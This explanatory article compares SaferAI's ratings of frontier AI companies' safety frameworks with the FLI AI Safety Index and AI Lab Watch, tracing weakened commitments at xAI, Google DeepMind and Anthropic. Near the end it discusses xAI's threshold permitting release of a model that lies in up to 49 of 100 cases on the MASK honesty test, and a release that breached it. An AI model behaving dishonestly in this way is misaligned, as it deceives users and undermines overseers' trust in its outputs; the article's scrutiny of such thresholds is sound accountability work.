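SaferAI re-scored two companies that changed their frameworks while it was writing the paper. xAI replaced its draft in August 2025 and fell from 18% to 16%. It dropped external testing of its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many places. For instance, xAI promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but in the final version it says only that it "may notify" them.

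xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The company had released that model without a model card (a report on its capabilities and safety tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A fall of two points seems small for all this, but much of what xAI did wrong lies outside the document that SaferAI marks.

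The new wording did not cause all of the fall. xAI's governance mark dropped from 23% to 16%, and one of the largest losses was for naming the people who own each risk, which fell from 75% to 25%. None of the changes SaferAI lists for xAI explains this loss, so SaferAI may have read the same commitment more strictly. It also lowered OpenAI's governance mark from 38% to 35%, although OpenAI had changed nothing.

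Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and several commitments became weaker:

- Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 leaves out the number.
- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might review safety decisions. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
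- Version 3.0 lets the company take into account how little risk a model adds to what competitors have already released.

The last change is probably the most important. If every developer measures its own risk against what the others have released, one careless release makes the next one easier to justify. Developers respond that fixed limits would put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors ignore them. Both points describe a problem that no company can solve alone.

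Despite these changes, Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20%. Its governance mark fell from 16% to 12%, which lowers the total by about a point, so its other marks must have risen enough to offset this. The most likely source is broader coverage of risks. The Future of Life Institute credits the company's updated framework with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. In SaferAI's paper, Google DeepMind is the only company that covers all four listed risk areas, and it gets 75% on that criterion. The criterion counts for 5% of the total, so a single step up from 50% to 75% would have added 1.25 points. SaferAI's list of changes doesn't show whether this happened, because it includes only changes that lowered a mark.

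Anthropic made the largest change. In February 2026, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of whether its competitors also paused. SaferAI had already finished its assessment, which scored version 2.2, from May 2025. SaferAI did credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes.

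SaferAI's published weights can be used to estimate roughly how the new policy would score. Anthropic scored 50% for its policy on halting development, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. A zero there would lower its total by about 1.6 points, and matching OpenAI's mark for a board risk committee would raise it by the same amount. Version 3 also requires a public report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models and how they might cause harm, which could earn marks for risk modelling. Anthropic could therefore give up its best-known commitment and keep nearly the same score. For readers who care mainly about whether a company would halt development, the score on that criterion is more useful than the total.

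The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, and Anthropic had reached version 3.2 of its own by the end of that month. The March 2026 scores therefore apply to frameworks that three of the five best-known developers have since replaced. According to the Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

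## Comparison with the FLI AI Safety Index and disputes over what the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the second edition of its AI Safety Index on the same day SaferAI published its second round of ratings. FLI grades companies on much more than their safety frameworks, but it relied on SaferAI's analysis for that part of the index.

### How FLI grades companies

The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. It gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six domains:

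- **Risk assessment:** the safety tests that companies ran on their current models
- **Current harms:** how safely the models behave, including how well they resist jailbreaks
- **Safety frameworks:** SaferAI's four dimensions
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling far more capable systems
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure, lobbying and protection for whistleblowers
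- **Information sharing:** openness about models, incidents and extreme risks

FLI also sent the companies a 34-question survey on matters they rarely disclose, such as how they use their models internally. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered.

Six outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the domains closest to their expertise. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). Anthropic came first with a C+ and DeepSeek last with an F.

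### How much the two reports overlap

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's press release, disclosed that the Index includes framework grades from SaferAI. More exactly, SaferAI supplied the analysis and its own marks, which FLI's reviewers turned into letter grades.

Press coverage mostly missed the analysis shared by the two reports. TIME introduced them as two new studies. Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with" FLI's, and its *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) presented the two as making the same case. Even the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* described SaferAI's results as similar to the Index's without mentioning the shared analysis.

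The overlap has only a small effect on the overall grades. The frameworks domain makes up one sixth of the FLI grade, and averaging the other five domains leaves all seven companies in the same order. It would raise Anthropic from 2.64 to 2.74, which is a B- on FLI's scale. Both reports put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and FLI's ranking is additional evidence for that order, although its reviewers saw SaferAI's marks along with the other material. The two reports are close to being a single piece of evidence about the quality of the frameworks themselves.

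The two organizations also had different reasons for moving OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind. Hardin attributes FLI's ranking to OpenAI's greater transparency, including its published whistleblowing policy and its answers to the survey. SaferAI counted none of that in its second round, where OpenAI's lead came entirely from its framework.

### Why the rankings differ

A third scorecard, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch, scores what companies do to prevent extreme risks from AI. The table shows its scores as of 13 July 2025 next to those of SaferAI and FLI.

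| Company | SaferAI | FLI, frameworks only | FLI, overall | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 2.15 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.0 (C) | 2.10 (C) | 17% |
| Meta | 22% | 1.5 (D+) | 1.06 (D) | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 1.5 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 21% |
| xAI | 18% | 1.5 (D+) | 1.23 (D) | 3% |
| Zhipu AI | not rated | 0 (F) | 0.62 (F) | not rated |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0 (F) | 0.37 (F) | 1% |

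SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and FLI disagree most clearly about Meta. Among the five companies that all three rated, Meta ranks third with SaferAI, fourth with AI Lab Watch and last with FLI. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to AI Lab Watch and FLI also counting things like research and model cards.

That can't be the whole explanation, because FLI's reviewers didn't put Meta ahead on frameworks either. They saw SaferAI's June totals of 26% for Meta, 22% for Google DeepMind and 19% for xAI, and gave all three companies the same score of 1.5. One reviewer said they gave more weight to risk treatment and governance because understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. The average of the June marks for those two dimensions alone is 20.5% for xAI, 19.5% for Google DeepMind and 17% for Meta. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind therefore depends on how much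 credit its risk modelling deserves.

Outside the frameworks domain, Meta does much worse than Google DeepMind. Nearly half of the gap between their FLI grades comes from information sharing, where the reviewers marked Meta down because its leaders publicly downplay extreme risks. Meta finishes behind even xAI, which scored zero for risk assessment. The reviewers gave xAI credit for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models and for Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, a vetoed California AI bill, while they penalized Meta for lobbying against AI regulation.

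AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind second, ahead of OpenAI, mainly because of its safety research. Stein-Perlman gives 14% of the weight to publishing such research and helping outside researchers. Google DeepMind scores 56% in that category and OpenAI 37%, which accounts for about 2.7 points of the roughly 3.6-point gap between them. Google DeepMind also does better on planning, but worse on sharing information about risks. Stein-Perlman cautions that he endorses "the words more than the numbers", since the scores and weights are largely his own judgment. FLI also used his tracker of safety research in its existential safety domain, so those two scorecards aren't fully independent either.

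The organizations also treat companies without frameworks differently. FLI gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek an F for having none, whereas SaferAI left both out of its ratings. FLI's approach penalizes companies for not publishing a framework, but it also puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage, as FLI acknowledges. China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to write voluntary policies.

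### Google DeepMind's objection

Google DeepMind gave the main public response among the rated companies. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports don't cover all of the company's safety efforts or all industry benchmarks, and that its approach "extends well beyond what's captured."

This criticism of SaferAI is partly right. SaferAI gives no credit for research or for tests that a company hasn't promised in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with strong internal practices can score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. They reply that companies ought to publish the practices SaferAI looks for. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but Stelling and colleagues regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to create.

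The objection is much weaker against FLI, which considered research, model cards and benchmarks. Its reviewers praised Google DeepMind's watermarking of AI-generated content, its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety documentation, but still gave it a C-. AI Lab Watch gave even more credit for research and scored the company at 21%. Counting more of Google DeepMind's work raises it from fourth among the five companies to third or second, but all three assessors still find large gaps.

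Google DeepMind had also not answered FLI's survey, which gave companies a chance to describe work that isn't public. It answered the surveys for the next two editions.

Evidence from outside a company's framework doesn't always favour the company. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google DeepMind released a simplified six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after opening the model to the public as a preview. British lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment the company had made at an international summit. They also complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing and that Google wouldn't confirm whether government agencies had taken part. This supports SaferAI's case for written commitments, since the lawmakers could point to a specific promise.

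### Promises that a company doesn't keep

xAI presents the opposite problem. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered the missing system card on 17 July, the day SaferAI published its ratings. Futurism quoted an OpenAI researcher, Boaz Barak, who noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish such documents.

In June, SaferAI had given xAI 90% for its commitment to share evaluation results with relevant stakeholders. Among the five companies in the sheet published by the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic scored as high. The mark had a weight of 1.25% and added about 1.1 points to xAI's total, so setting it to zero would hardly have changed the ranking. But a broken promise should also lower confidence in the promises nobody has tested yet, and SaferAI's method cannot account for that.

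FLI finished grading too early to consider Grok 4, but it gave xAI an F for risk assessment because it found no tests of the earlier Grok 3 for dangerous capabilities. On this point, FLI's focus on conduct was a better warning than the framework.

xAI published its final framework and its first model card in August 2025. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the threshold for misalignment, which allows xAI to release a model if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model could lie in 49 of 100 cases and still pass. Stein-Perlman also argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

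xAI then broke this lenient rule almost at once. The Information reported, citing company documents, that the release of the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 violated the new policy, as AI Lab Watch had pointed out. xAI argued that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes, the framework makes no exception for a model's intended use.

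This episode gives some support to SaferAI's approach. Stein-Perlman could identify the violation because xAI had committed to a specific number. If the framework had promised only an "acceptable" level of honesty, xAI could have claimed to comply. A precise promise is more useful to outsiders than a vague one, even if the company breaks it, as long as someone notices the violation.

### Commitments that are precise but weak

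Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company can earn marks for a capability threshold even if a model would become dangerous long before reaching it. The company in the invented bioweapon example set its threshold at 50% on a laboratory test, but a threshold of 95% would be just as numerical and far less safe.

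SaferAI partly checks for this with another criterion, which covers whether a company has used risk modelling to show that its thresholds keep risk below its tolerance. In the June weights, this criterion counts for 3.25% of the total, compared with about 2.2% for having numerical KRI thresholds at all. A company that chose 95% would have to justify it or lose those marks. But the check works poorly while companies' risk tolerances are so vague, because there is little to compare the remaining risk with.

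SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute may really disagree about Meta. In June SaferAI gave Meta 90% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, the highest mark among the five companies. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but found that the trigger for safeguards was "set too high" and that Meta hadn't defined who would halt development or how. A policy of halting development does little to constrain a company that expects never to reach the point where the policy applies.

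SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, but the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group. Whether this makes the group useless depends on how often the leadership does so, which readers can't learn from a framework.

There seems to be little other detailed criticism of SaferAI's ratings, and SaferAI itself gives the fullest account of their limits. A more basic objection is that frameworks may not deserve this much attention, because companies can rewrite them and a company that lobbies for binding rules might do more for safety than one with a well-written voluntary policy. FLI partly addresses this objection by grading lobbying. SaferAI doesn't grade lobbying, but its detailed criteria could help legislators decide what to require.

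### Later editions of the FLI Index

FLI still uses SaferAI's work, but less directly. For Winter 2025, it took SaferAI's set of indicators and left all scoring to its own reviewers. It did the same for Summer 2026, when SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence. The grades for frameworks have changed as follows:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
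| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |

These grades are hard to compare over time. Between the first two editions in the table, Anthropic's grade rose from 2.15 to 2.65 although it hadn't changed its framework, and DeepSeek's rose from 0 to 0.55 although it hadn't published a framework. The panel's membership had changed, and the reviewers were apparently about half a grade point more generous.

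That probably explains around half of Google DeepMind's rise from 1.5 to 2.45. The rest may reflect the broader risk coverage of its new framework, which did not change SaferAI's total for the company. FLI's grade is more informative here for readers who care mostly about which dangers a framework covers, while SaferAI's marks are more useful to those who want firm promises.

For the Summer 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies. The Future of Life Institute concluded that companies had published fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The reviewers considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because its framework names nobody with the authority to act on them.

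Anthropic received its best grade for frameworks even though a reviewer in the same edition accused it of undermining frameworks across the industry by retreating from its pause commitment. Its definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews evidently outweighed that retreat. FLI's letter grades, like SaferAI's totals, can therefore hide the loss of an important commitment.

### Audits in Illinois

None of these assessors can see whether a company follows its framework internally. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company with sparse documents from a careless one with detailed documents.

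Audits required by Illinois may provide some of the missing evidence. SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the promised tests before a release, whether its safeguards met their targets and whether its risk committee discussed the results. An auditor at xAI could have compared the MASK results with the release rule before an outsider spotted the discrepancy.

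How much this helps will depend on how independent the auditors are and what standard they apply. FLI's reviewers already worry that companies pay some of their outside testers and restrict what they may publish. If auditors mainly check a company against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. SaferAI's marks for precise wording would then become more useful, because they would show in advance which commitments are specific enough for an auditor to identify a breach.
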